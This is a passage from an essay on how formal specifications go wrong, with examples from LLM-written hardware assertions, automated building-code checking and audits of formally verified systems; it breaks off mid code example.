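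*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to temporal logic. The software keeps a large set of candidate formulas and generates sequences of events on which two of them disagree. For a delivery robot, one candidate requires a delivery after every pickup, while another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The user sees "pickup, pickup, deliver" and decides whether that is acceptable, without reading a formula. When it compared every candidate, the software identified all 36 target formulas, using fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples. However, the user in these tests was a program that never made a mistake, and a single wrong label from a real person would eliminate the right formula.

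### From puzzles to building codes

These experiments differ from professional reviews in ways that could make people look worse at reading specifications than they are. Most of Siu and colleagues' participants had never seen temporal logic, and everyone was new to the game. An engineer reviewing a contract for a program knows the system, can run it on examples, and may spend weeks on a document that colleagues will also read. The 29 researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study made fewer errors than the students, even without their usual tools.

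Other differences suggest that real reviews are harder. The problems in the experiments, like the benchmark tasks, were small and had definite answers, which regulations often lack. Regulations are also entirely about real objects, and even trained readers of Z reasoned less carefully when a specification described real objects. The 86 programmers found it hard to judge a postcondition of one or two lines, so there is little reason to expect a customer to do better when approving formal rules drawn from a company policy.

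Reviewers' errors add up in a long specification. In the earlier example of a 300-clause building code with six wrong clauses, a reviewer as accurate as the programmers who judged postconditions would flag about three of the wrong clauses, along with 77 correct ones, and approve the other three wrong clauses. A second reviewer would help less if nearly everyone misses some faults, as happened with the shared-elements postcondition.

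Examples should carry over to regulations better than formulas do, because a building official can judge a drawing of a corridor without knowing any logic. A little practical support for this comes from driving safety. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) turns an international standard's descriptions of dangerous traffic situations into formulas. It reports that a tool displaying examples of what a formula permits was useful in this work, even to researchers with a background in logic. This is a report by experts on their own work, not an experiment.

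The wall-to-wall and clear-width formulas for the corridor rule give different results for the corridor with the handrail, so software like TiCoder would show the official that corridor and ask. It would not ask about the tenant's cabinets, because neither formula covers obstructions and the plan would satisfy both. For the same reason, if all ten programs for removing duplicates kept one copy of each number, every test would score 0 and the user might never learn that there was another reading.

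## Benchmarks in chip design

Chip designers write machine-checkable requirements more routinely than most programmers do, because nobody can patch the wiring of a finished chip, and a fault that survives until manufacture can force a company to make the chip again. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which the average project had more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers at its peak.

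The design is a circuit description in a language such as Verilog. It looks like a program, but it describes wires and registers, which are small memories that update on the ticks of a clock. The specification is a set of *assertions*, which state what the signals on those wires must do over time. "If a request arrives, an acknowledgement follows within two cycles" looks like this in SystemVerilog, the usual language for assertions:

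```
req |-> ##[1:2] ack
```

The arrow means "if … then", and `##[1:2]` means "one or two clock cycles later". If `req` is on in cycle 5, `ack` must be on in cycle 6 or 7. Engineers can check for violations in simulation, or use a formal verifier to try to prove that no sequence of inputs can cause one.

### A request that never arrives

If a designer connects the request wire to the wrong place, so that `req` is always off, the assertion passes even if the acknowledgement logic is broken, because there are no requests to check. This is the same vacuity as in the building plan without "exit" tags.

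In 1997 Beer and colleagues described a way to detect vacuous passes automatically. The tool replaces part of a proved assertion with a stricter condition and runs the verifier again. For the assertion "if a request arrives, then an acknowledgement follows within two cycles", it would replace "an acknowledgement follows within two cycles" with "false". The new assertion, "if a request arrives, then false", can hold only if no request ever arrives. If the circuit passes this version too, the original proof did not depend on the acknowledgement, and the tool reports a vacuous pass. This first method worked only for a restricted set of formulas. According to Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Kupferman and Vardi later extended it to more expressive formulas and examined the parts of each formula in finer detail.

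Checking more parts also produces more false alarms. Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* discusses the requirement that whenever a car approaches a traffic light, the light eventually turns green. Many lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is waiting. The requirement still holds when the tool replaces "a car approaches" with "true", so the tool reports vacuity although nothing is wrong. Designers who see many such reports start to ignore them all.

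Ben-David and Kupferman therefore rank the reports. They ask how likely the more demanding formula would be to hold if a coin toss set every signal in every cycle, forever. "No car ever approaches" would have probability 0, so a system in which it holds deserves a look. "The light keeps turning green" would have probability 1, so that report goes to the bottom of the list. (The two-cycle deadline in our example defeats this simple ranking. Random signals would sooner or later leave two cycles in a row without an acknowledgement, so both of its stricter versions have probability 0.)

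Developers of tools that use language models to write assertions have been slow to add these checks. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven earlier systems and found vacuity checking in none of them. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) tested two more recent tools on two circuits and found that 22% to 33% of their assertions were vacuous. Several assertions named signals that the circuits didn't have, so their conditions could never be true. The tools' coverage scores, which are supposed to measure how much of the circuit the assertions examine, were still between 70% and 86%. Mali and Karfa attribute the high scores mainly to the vacuous assertions.

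### Reading the document or reading the circuit

A model that writes assertions can work from the technical document that describes the circuit, from the circuit itself, or from both. Engineers call the document the specification, although it is in ordinary language and no verifier can use it directly. *DeepAssert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with both sources. The document is often ambiguous and incomplete, and omits implementation details. The circuit contains those details but may also contain bugs. Assertions drawn from a buggy circuit can inherit its bugs and then pass, much as GPT-5.5 and other models copied the mistakes of faulty C programs into their postconditions.

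Mali and Karfa use the example of a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers. It works column by column, as people do on paper. Each column adds two input bits and the carry from the previous column, and it should pass on a carry if at least two of the three are 1. In the faulty version, the designer has mistyped the formula, and a column passes on a carry only if both of its input bits are 1. The circuit then calculates 3 + 1 = 0, because the second column fails to pass on a carry. An assertion that describes the faulty carry would pass on this circuit and fail on a correct one. When a model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty circuit, the verifier could prove only five of them on the correct adder.

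Models can also generate incorrect assertions for a correct circuit. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Hardware Verification*, Menon, Miftah and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o code in which a register returns to its idle state in the same clock cycle as the reset signal. GPT-4o's assertions checked for the idle state one cycle later. In SystemVerilog the two versions differ by a single character, since `|->` refers to the same cycle and `|=>` to the next.

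DeepAssert attempts a compromise by taking from the circuit only the inputs and outputs of each module and the connections between modules, which it assumes are correct. A model then combines these with the document to infer what each module should do. This allows assertions about the inside of a circuit, which can catch errors sooner. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues planted an error in a SHA-3 hash circuit, an assertion about the affected module failed within two clock cycles, while one about the whole circuit took ten. But the description of each module is still a model's guess at what the designers intended. The experiments also took the connections from correct circuits, so they don't show how well the method avoids inheriting bugs.

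Some tools instead revise each assertion until the circuit passes it. Mali and Karfa compared three tools on a serial-port circuit. The one that revised its assertions in response to the verifier's messages ended with 107 of 276 proved, while the two that didn't had 29 of 249 and 27 of 253. Mali and Karfa recommend such revision, but if the circuit is wrong, revising an assertion can hide a bug that it had caught.

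### A benchmark that withholds the correct circuit

Several earlier benchmarks let the model read a correct circuit, which it then only has to translate into assertions. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *AssertLLM2* that engineers don't have a correct circuit when they need assertions, since they use assertions to find out whether the circuit is correct.

The AssertLLM2 benchmark contains 83 open-source designs, ranging from serial-port controllers to processors. In one setting, the model being tested reads only a description of the circuit. In the other, it also reads a version of the circuit with five planted bugs. Wu and colleagues use the correct circuit only for grading.

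A useless assertion can be both syntactically valid and provable, so the scoring has to cover more than these two properties. For example, in the DeepAssert experiments, an older tool produced an assertion that a certain signal is one bit wide. AssertLLM2 therefore also measures how much of the circuit feeds into the signals the assertions mention (*cone-of-influence coverage*) and how much of the circuit the verifier needed for the proofs (*proof coverage*). An assertion about the last signal in a long chain can score high on the first measure and low on the second.

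The most informative measure is the *bug kill ratio*. For each design, Wu and colleagues made 20 copies with one bug each, for example by deleting an "if" branch or swapping two connections, and used a separate tool to confirm that each copy behaves differently from the original. They then took the assertions that the verifier had proved on the correct circuit and counted the copies on which at least one of them failed. These are the results for models that read only the description:

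| Model | Valid syntax | Proved, per design | Cone of influence | Proof coverage | Bugs caught, one run | Bugs caught, three runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 21 of 38 | 66% | 23% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 22 of 30 | 62% | 22% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 13 of 20 | 62% | 20% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 13 of 22 | 59% | 17% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
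| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 78% | 8 of 18 | 55% | 13% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 89% | 5 of 13 | 37% | 9% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

Most of these models scored around 90% on syntax, but the best of them caught fewer than one bug in eight. The bug kill ratio estimates *d*, the chance that the specification catches a wrong design, and *a* is 1 because only assertions that hold on the correct circuit are included. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's assertions, a pass multiplies the odds that a circuit is right by 1 / (1 − 0.117), or about 1.13. A circuit with a 50% chance of being right before the check has a 53% chance after passing.

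In practice, an engineer would be worse off, with no correct circuit to filter the assertions against. On average, the verifier failed to prove 17 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 38 assertions on the correct design, either because they were wrong or because time ran out. The engineer would have to check each failure to decide whether the circuit or the assertion was wrong.

Current models probably do much better than the six in the table, which all date from 2025. The improvement would have to be measured to know whether it is as large as the one on Zhang and colleagues' textbook statements, because translating a given statement is a different task from deciding which properties of a processor need checking.

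The second setting shows how reading a buggy circuit affects the model. Wu and colleagues report detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 12 designs. On a small encryption circuit, the model caught far more of the planted bugs when it read the description and the buggy circuit than when it worked from a correct circuit, presumably because it noticed where the description and the buggy circuit disagreed. On larger designs such as the processor openMSP430, reading the buggy circuit made its assertions substantially worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that bugs are harder to locate in a large circuit, so the model may follow the faulty behaviour. Each design had five bugs, so the results for individual designs are rough.

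The planted bugs are all small local slips, and none represents a designer's misunderstanding of the document, so the ratio provides little information about *d* for misreadings. Zheng and colleagues add that an assertion can catch a bug without expressing the original requirement. In *SpecAlign*, Imperial (2026) tries to measure directly how well assertions match the document. A model reasons several times about whether each assertion follows from the document, and the majority verdict counts. This method requires no correct circuit, but it relies on a model's reading of the same ambiguous text.

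### One adder, described three ways

Mali and Karfa studied the effect of that ambiguity on one circuit, the correct version of the four-bit adder. They had a model rewrite the adder's description at moderate and high levels of ambiguity. They told the model to weaken the exact behaviour, the bit-level rules and the examples without adding or contradicting anything.

A model wrote 20 assertions from the original description, 15 from the moderately ambiguous version and 8 from the highly ambiguous one. The set of 8 used signal names that don't occur in the circuit. The verifier proved every assertion in the two sets from ambiguous descriptions. Formal coverage, a combined measure of how thoroughly the proofs exercise the circuit, was 15.9% for the set of 15 and 7.5% for the set of 8.

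One case is enough to show that assertions can have a perfect pass rate while checking very little, but measuring how quickly assertions get worse as documents become less precise would take more than this test of one small circuit with one rewriting at each level. The number of assertions is also a poor guide to their quality, because a single assertion that the output equals the sum of the inputs would determine the adder's answer for all 512 possible inputs.

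The instructions also mostly removed detail, which makes a document vague or incomplete. A sentence with two definite readings might have a different effect, because the model could pick the wrong one and write many precise assertions for it. Those assertions would fail on a correct circuit but pass on one whose designer had misread the sentence in the same way.

AssertLLM2 includes a similar comparison using a real document, the documentation for a circuit that calculates trigonometric functions. Wu and colleagues gave the model either the original or a version that they had reorganised and experts had checked. Cone-of-influence coverage fell from 76% with the reorganised version to 37% with the original, and proof coverage fell from 11% to 6%. The main scores all come from reorganised versions, so they may overstate how well models would do with ordinary documentation.

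### Layout rules from the factory

The gap is much smaller for the rules about a chip's physical layout, the pattern of shapes that the factory will produce in silicon and metal. If two shapes are too close together, the factory may not be able to make them reliably. *Rule2DRC* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) explains that factories publish these rules both as text for people and as a program that checks a layout. If a rule requires a separation of at least 5 micrometres, a layout with 4.999 fails and one with 5.000 passes. Anyone unsure how to measure the separation can run the program to find out.

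With the corridor rule, the fire authority knew the intent, but a programmer elsewhere wrote the formula. In chip design, the factory knows the intent and writes the formula itself. It also has a strong reason to correct mistakes, because a check that is too weak lets bad layouts onto its own production line, although contracts decide who pays for the spoiled chips. It discovers such mistakes fairly soon, when it tests the chips, whereas a corridor that is too narrow may go unnoticed until there is a fire.

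The text of a design rule doesn't always specify the full check. Kim and colleagues had to filter out ambiguous rules when they built a benchmark from a real factory's published documentation. *DRC-Coder* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule whose text required a gap of more than one grid unit between neighbouring pieces of metal. The commercial checking program also required that gap between the metal and the edge of the layout, which the text didn't mention, so a check based only on the text would have been too weak.

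Chang and colleagues' system, built on GPT-4o, found such conditions by comparing its checks with the commercial program's and revising them until the results matched. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, was a perfect 1.000, compared with 0.631 for ordinary prompting. Kim and colleagues point out that this method requires a correct checker or layouts labeled by hand, and that a system can tune itself to a fixed set of examples.

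Without those verdicts, three open-weight models wrote a correct check at the first attempt for only 14% to 33% of Kim and colleagues' 1,000 rules. Most of the failures were obvious. For the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, 32.5% of the programs were correct and 48.5% didn't run. The remaining 19% ran but gave a wrong verdict on at least one test layout. More than a third of the programs that ran were therefore wrong, even though the rules were numerical and Kim and colleagues had removed the ambiguous ones.

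## Building regulations: studies of rule texts and automated plan checking

Chip factories publish their layout rules both as text for people and as a program. Building authorities mostly publish only the text, so others have to write the checking program, which assesses a building design without changing it. Pauwels and Zhang (2015), in *Semantic Rule-checking for Regulation Compliance Checking*, quote an older definition of such software that lists its possible results as "pass", "fail", "warning" and "unknown".

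### Four stages

Automated plan checking has four stages. First, somebody interprets the rule and writes it in a form that a computer can run. Second, somebody prepares the *building information model* (BIM), a file in which every wall, door and room is an object with its own shape and properties. Third, software runs the check, and fourth, it reports the results. For the invented corridor rule, the first stage defines "wide" and the second ensures that exit corridors are tagged "exit".

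Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, call the first stage the main challenge. Solihin and Eastman (2016), in *A knowledge representation approach in BIM rule requirement analysis*, explain why, drawing on CORENET ePlanCheck, Singapore's early national checking system. Much of what a rule requires depends on assumptions and exceptions that experienced officials know but the text leaves out. Analysts had to interview these officials, and the programmers who wrote the checks weren't at the interviews. Passing documents from one team to the next led to "plenty of 'lost in translation' cases".

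Interpreting a rule could take as much as 30% of the time needed to implement it. Misinterpretations are also easy to miss, because a program based on a misread rule still runs.

Professionals also disagree about what rules mean. Solihin and Eastman cite a 2012 study by the industry group Fiatech, which found that officers interpret the same rules differently depending on their experience and where they work. Some of the Singapore rules were revised several times for this reason. Xue and Zhang, cited by Shi and colleagues, compared how experts write building rules in logic. On average, two experts shared about 37% of the terms that either of them used, a distance of 0.63 on a scale from 0 (identical terms) to 1 (none in common). This exaggerates the disagreement, because experts who use different names for the same thing are counted as differing.

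### Sorting clauses

*Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development* (Solihin and Eastman, 2015) sorts building rules into four classes by what a computer needs in order to check them. Class 1 rules need only data that the model already contains, such as the width of a door. Class 2 rules need a simple calculation from those data. Class 3 rules need the program to build a new data structure first, such as a map of every escape route. Class 4 rules state a goal, and the designer has to supply evidence that the design meets it.

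Zhang et al. (2023) later examined six healthcare building regulations to find what a language for writing such rules must be able to express. They list 18 capabilities, 16 required and two desirable, and find that existing methods work only for limited types of rules.

Both schemes concern how hard a rule is to compute, which is a different question from whether its meaning is settled. The NSW Department of Planning's *Apartment Design Guide* (2023), which architects use for blocks of flats in New South Wales, has clauses that differ in both respects:

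| Kind of clause | Example from the guide |
|---|---|
| Numerical | Ceilings in habitable rooms are at least 2.7 m high |
| Dependent on another clause | Courtyards used for daylight keep the privacy distances in a separate section |
| In need of judgement | Rooms are "well proportioned" |
| Performance goal | The layout is "functional, well organised and provides a high standard of amenity" |

The guide's sections on sunlight, ventilation, ceiling heights and apartment layout contain twelve objectives, all stated as goals. Six have numerical criteria, and the other six have only guidance. For two of the six with numerical criteria, the guidance also describes when a design may miss those criteria. Even though the guide is fairly numerical, a program that checked every number would cover half of the objectives in these sections, and two of those only partly. One document can't show how common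 each kind of clause is elsewhere.

### One clause, six decisions

The guide's clause on apartment size looks easy to formalise. A studio needs an internal area of at least 35 m², a one-bedroom flat 50 m², a two-bedroom flat 70 m² and a three-bedroom flat 90 m². These areas include one bathroom, and each additional bathroom adds 5 m². A fourth bedroom and any further ones add 12 m² each. A translation might look like this:

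```
required = 35, 50, 70 or 90, for 0, 1, 2 or 3 bedrooms
above 3 bedrooms: required = 90 + 12 * (bedrooms - 3)
required = required + 5 * (bathrooms - 1)
if internal_area >= required: pass
otherwise: send to an officer
```

Every number comes from the text. The translator still has to make at least six decisions that the clause doesn't settle:

| Open question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
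| Is a 7 m² "study" beside one bedroom a second bedroom? | No: the flat needs 50 m² | Yes: it needs 70 m² |
| In a two-bedroom flat, is a second toilet without a shower a bathroom? | No: 70 m² | Yes: 75 m² |
| Does the floor under internal walls count as internal area? | Yes: 71 m², passes | No: 68 m², falls short |
| Is a flat that divides into a studio and a one-bedroom unit one flat? | Yes: 70 m² as a two-bedroom flat | No: 35 + 50 = 85 m² |
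| Does 69.96 m² count as 70? | Yes, after rounding | No |
| What happens to a flat that is too small? | It fails | An officer considers it |

Definitions elsewhere in the law may answer some of these questions, but the translator has to find them. The guide counts dual-key apartments, which are flats that divide in two, as two units under the national building code and when calculating the mix of flats in a block, but it doesn't mention minimum areas for them. Another clause requires bedrooms to be at least 9 m², but a 7 m² room could still be either an unlawful bedroom or a lawful study, and the required area of the whole flat depends on which it is.

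The criteria "require" the minimum areas, but the guidance below them lets applicants use furniture layouts to show that an undersized flat is well designed. Such cases "would be assessed on their merits". The Urban Taskforce, a property developers' group, nevertheless describes the sizes as mandatory minimums.

Gautam, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks*, had a language model translate the same requirement. For two-bedroom flats, the rule amounts to this:

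```
if apartment_type = "2bed", then internal_area_m2 >= 70
```

The rule is too weak for some flats because it omits the number of bathrooms. It passes a 72 m² flat with two bedrooms and two bathrooms, which needs 75 m². It is also too strong for some flats below its minimum area, because it scores every such flat as zero without assessing it on its merits.

The model worked from a table in an earlier research project, which is probably where the bathroom allowance was lost. The table added 5 m² for a second bathroom only in flats with three or more bedrooms. The model copied the table's 70 m² correctly, so checking its area requirement against the table would not have revealed the error. Only a check against the official guide would show that a second bathroom adds 5 m² in a two-bedroom flat too.

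### Errors in reading the rule

In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models turn rules into Python scripts that run inside Revit, a widely used design program. They used 12 rules, mostly from American building codes, and building models of a house and an office. On five of the rules, the "success rate", the share of attempts that produced a working script, ranged from 0% for two of the eight systems to 76.7% for Grok. These systems are all old now, and current ones would surely write working scripts more often.

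A working script can still check the wrong thing. The descriptions of the scripts reveal at least three that did:

| Rule | What the script checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The required exit is at least 36 inches wide | Every door | Narrow interior doors fail |
| One room has at least 120 square feet, and other habitable rooms except kitchens have 70 | 120 square feet for every habitable room | A lawful bedroom of 100 square feet fails |
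| Offices get 5 cubic feet of air per minute for each person, plus 0.06 per square foot | Only the 0.06 per square foot | A crowded room with too little air passes |

In the house, the first script reported nine doors as non-compliant, including two less than 16 inches wide that were clearly not meant as the exit. An architect would soon notice that mistake, but the ventilation error is more dangerous. A 300-square-foot meeting room with ten people needs 50 + 18 = 68 cubic feet of air per minute, and the script would accept 18. Madireddy and colleagues sent error messages back to the model until each script ran, but none of these three mistakes produces an error message.

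Shi and colleagues studied how to interpret rules, separately from any building. Their data come from a real project in Singapore that had turned clauses on fire safety, drainage and sewerage into tested programs. From each program they kept only a *skeleton*, the names of its functions and how they nest. This left 732 pairs of clause and skeleton, 664 for training and 68 for testing. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate the skeletons. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote 16 versions for each clause and received higher rewards for versions closer to the reference skeleton.

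The trained model's skeletons needed an average of 22 structural edits to match the reference, compared with 24 to 38 for five larger general models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, that were shown one or two examples. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of functions that weren't in the reference from 21.6 to 18.6 per clause. Some of these extra functions were harmless. For example, one did the same job as a reference function under another name.

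This is good evidence that training helps a model write in a particular project's style, but not that the model reads rules correctly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the finished checks would work. One of their clauses limits the distance from any point in a flat to its entrance door to 20 m. That limit would normally be in the part of the program they removed, so somebody could fill in the wrong distance even if the skeleton matched perfectly.

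### Errors in reading the plan

A program can apply a correct rule and still give the wrong result if it misreads the building. Gautam and colleagues propose a complete system for checking flats from images of floor plans, but they haven't yet tested it as a whole. They tried a small vision-language model on two plans. On a plan with room labels, it identified the rooms but apparently misread a dimension of 17'4" as 11'4". On an unlabelled plan of 15 flats, it counted only six and reported one bedroom in each, when they all had two. A checker using that bedroom count would require a minimum area of 50 m² instead of 70 m², so it would pass a two-bedroom flat of 55 m² even if the rule had been translated correctly.

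Building information models already store rooms and doors as separate objects, but a checking program still has to measure them. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that each parking bay "shall be 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long". A designer may have drawn the bay as a solid slab, as painted lines or as an object with width and length fields, and those fields may be out of date. The study compares four reasonable ways of measuring a bay. Each gives wrong answers for some drawings, and none correctly measures the clear width when a column sticks into the bay.

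ARCHER, which Anand and colleagues built at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, divides the work between experts in the building rules and AI agents. The experts write the logic as a flow chart, without programming, and label the correct result for each object in a sample building. The agents then plan, write and test a Python program until its results match the labels, for up to 30 rounds. Results can include "alert", for a mistake in the building file, and "manual check", for cases that need a person. For example, a parking bay 10 m long gets a manual check because it is more likely to be a drawing error than a real bay of that length.

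The test used ten requirements based on real codes, with 245 labelled objects for training and 270 for testing. An object counted as wrong if the program mislabelled or missed it. ARCHER's average accuracy was 97.6% with GPT-5.5, 95.4% with DeepSeek-v4-flash, 91.4% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 55.6% with an open model running on a single desktop machine. Its average across the four models was 85.0%, compared with 46.8% for agents that wrote the program in one pass without the labelled examples. The hardest requirements involved relations between many objects, such as tracing which manholes a sewer pipe connects, as expected from the 2015 classification.

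Nearly all of this accuracy concerns reading the plan, because the experts had already interpreted the rules. Anand and colleagues point out that nobody has studied how reliably experts write and check the flow charts. The figures may also be slightly too high, since the study reports the best version of each program and its formula picks that version by test score. The score also combines wrong passes with wrong failures, so *d*, the chance that a check catches a wrong design, can't be calculated from it.

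A program can also do well on its tests and still have a gap that another test would expose. The car parking tests included a bay on a 25-degree slope. The bay is 5.05 m long but measures only about 4.6 m on a flat plan, so a program that takes the length from the plan would wrongly reject it. The published program for the separate motorcycle bay requirement measures length this way. It would reject a 2.6 m bay on the same slope, although the minimum is 2.5 m. The unusual cases in the motorcycle bay tests concerned which room a bay belongs to, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

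The same program accepts bays up to 5 mm narrower than the 1.2 m minimum. Some tolerance is sensible in geometry software, but an expert who reads only the flow chart might not know that the program allows it.

Mistakes can also enter at the reporting stage. Madireddy and colleagues had a language model write a report on the exit rule from the measurements. The model approved doors 0.90 m wide, although the required 36 inches is 0.914 m. In the sample output from Gautam and colleagues, one field gives a flat's area as 80 m² while the accompanying message gives 82 m². Both are above the 70 m² threshold, so the result was still right.

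### Who writes the program, and who overrules it

In Singapore's ePlanCheck, analysts interviewed the agency responsible for each rule and then wrote an explanation of the rule, with diagrams, exceptions and a section for recording acceptance of the interpretation. Programmers then wrote the check. The agency could therefore approve the interpretation in ordinary language, but Solihin and Eastman call hard-coded checks of this kind a black box to their users. *ARCHER* describes the result as a separation between authority over intent and authority over implementation. The official who understands the rule can't read the program, and the programmer may not know what the rule is for.

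A French project tried to narrow that separation. According to *Towards French Smart Building Code* (2019), working groups of experts rewrote the regulations as short sentences that start with "IF" and end with "THEN NON-COMPLIANT". Computer scientists turned each sentence into a database query but kept the experts' vocabulary, so that the experts could still follow the queries.

Rule-makers can also do the translation themselves. Hjelseth (2015) reports that BREEAM, a British scheme for rating buildings' environmental performance, turned its own requirements into computable rules. Software vendors are another source, since companies can sell rule specifications as a service, separately from the building model (Hjelseth, 2016). With systems like the one by Madireddy and colleagues, even the applicant can produce the rules. That is useful for finding mistakes before submitting a plan, but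 an authority shouldn't accept the result as proof of compliance, because an applicant can keep generating scripts until one passes the plan.

When the text and the program disagree, which one prevails depends on the program's legal status. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) reports that this status still needs to be better defined. It cites a report, *Legislation as Code*, which supports computer models of law if they are legally correct and people can assess how the modellers interpreted the law. Unless a legislature gives the program legal force, the text remains the law, and the official handling the application has to decide, subject to any appeal.

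Appeals will mostly correct checks that are too strict. An architect whose unlawful plan passes has no reason to complain and probably doesn't know the plan is unlawful, so appeals alone will leave overly lenient checks uncorrected.

### Official code or official discretion

The best argument for having regulators publish the program is that they know the intent behind the rules. If each vendor translates the apartment guide separately, each must make the same six decisions about apartment size, and the same apartment may pass in one program and fail in another. An official version would settle those decisions once, in public. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which is mainly about rules for AI agents, adds that the more law is available as code, the more of it software can check at the moment somebody acts.

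Official code would also make it practical to check whether rules work. In the research project behind the apartment-size table, assistants with architectural training measured the plans of 172 buildings, with 10,553 flats, by hand. Repeating that work after each rule change would be slow and expensive.

Some evidence suggests that numerical rules produce better buildings. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Allouf, Martel and March, who compared five apartment buildings in Melbourne, where officials had more discretion, with five in Sydney, where the rules were more prescriptive. They looked at three typical flats in each building. Measurable standards seemed to give more consistent space, daylight and storage. But ten buildings is a small sample, and the two cities differ in other ways.

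The case for discretion is that vague words often serve a purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favours turning much more law into code, but accepts that words like "reasonable" resist formalisation "because they are supposed to", since they leave room for context and changing social norms (Hart's open texture). Australian commentators cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* hold that only prescriptive rules are easy to turn into code, and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker.

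The guide's sunlight rule, for example, says that at least 70% of the flats in a Sydney building should get two hours of direct sun in midwinter. Suppose a block of 40 flats stands beside a railway, and the architect turns the living rooms away from the noise. Only 24 flats then get enough sun, not the 28 needed to meet the rule. The guide specifically mentions this situation and lets the architect show how the site prevents the design from meeting the number and how the building still achieves the objective. A program that rejects the block on the number alone enforces a stricter rule than the department wrote.

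I think regulators should publish code for their numerical clauses, and that code should be able to refer a case to an official. Officials can exercise discretion without measuring every bedroom by hand, and they would have more time for the flats that don't meet the numbers if code checked the ones that do. The code should also record how it settles questions that the text leaves open, such as whether a second toilet counts as a bathroom, so that architects can see and challenge those decisions.

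Referring only failed plans to officials would still miss some bad designs. A two-bedroom flat can have 70 m² and waste a quarter of it on a winding corridor. It meets the area requirement but hardly the objective of a functional, well-organised layout, and officials would never see it. They would therefore need to review a sample of the plans that pass too, which would also be their best chance of discovering where the code is too weak.

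## Bugs found in formally verified systems

Researchers have audited software that already had machine-checked proofs. They traced each bug they found to the specification, an unverified part, the underlying software or the verifier.

### Three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The copies have to stay consistent even when servers crash or messages go missing, which takes an intricate protocol, and the developers had proved that their code followed one. By reading the code and simulating network and disk faults, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

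| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified layer between the proved code and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi erases its old snapshot before the new one is safely on disk, so a crash in between loses data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification accepts a server that carries out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |

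Most of the 11 bugs in this layer came from false assumptions about the environment in which the systems run. Verdi's programmers assumed that a single operating system call would return a client's whole request. When the call returned only part of it, the server crashed. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer value. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in this layer.

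One of the 11 bugs was in code generated from a verified function. The function lists the requests that a lagging server has missed, and it calls itself once for each entry. The proof didn't cover memory use, and the function ran out of stack memory and crashed when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the program to carry out a repeated request only once. Suppose a client asks for a counter to go up by 1, the reply gets lost, and the client sends the request again. IronFleet recognises the repeat and adds 1 only once, but when Fonseca and colleagues switched off this recognition by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The gap had not yet harmed anyone. IronFleet's developers had known about it and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, didn't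 include this requirement. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Other programmers use the word more broadly and could have relied on a guarantee that IronFleet's developers hadn't proved.

The other specification bug was a vacuous check. A sample program for Chapar was supposed to check that anyone who sees the post "Uploaded" can also see the photo. Instead, it tested whether the post was empty, and only when the post read "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

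IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the error count, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover supplied with IronFleet could not start because its libraries were incompatible. Together, these two faults could make the tool approve any program. The tool faults that let incorrect programs pass were all outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

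Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in the three verified systems and found none. In a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users. But they also give a good reason to expect few bugs in proved code. A mistake there survives only if a fault in the specification or the verifier hides it.

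Protocols are still hard to get right without proofs. *Specula* (2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 concurrent and distributed systems, 207 of them new. In one widely used library, a lead server with a stalled disk keeps sending signals that it is running, so the other servers never elect a replacement and the group stops accepting changes.

### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program, provided the source program has no undefined behavior. In 2011, Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled them with CompCert and ten other compilers, and compared how the compiled programs behaved. According to Fonseca and colleagues' summary, Yang's team found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert.

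Six of the 11 made CompCert silently produce wrong code, and all six were in its front end, which prepares the C program before the proved part takes over. This function exposed one of them:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
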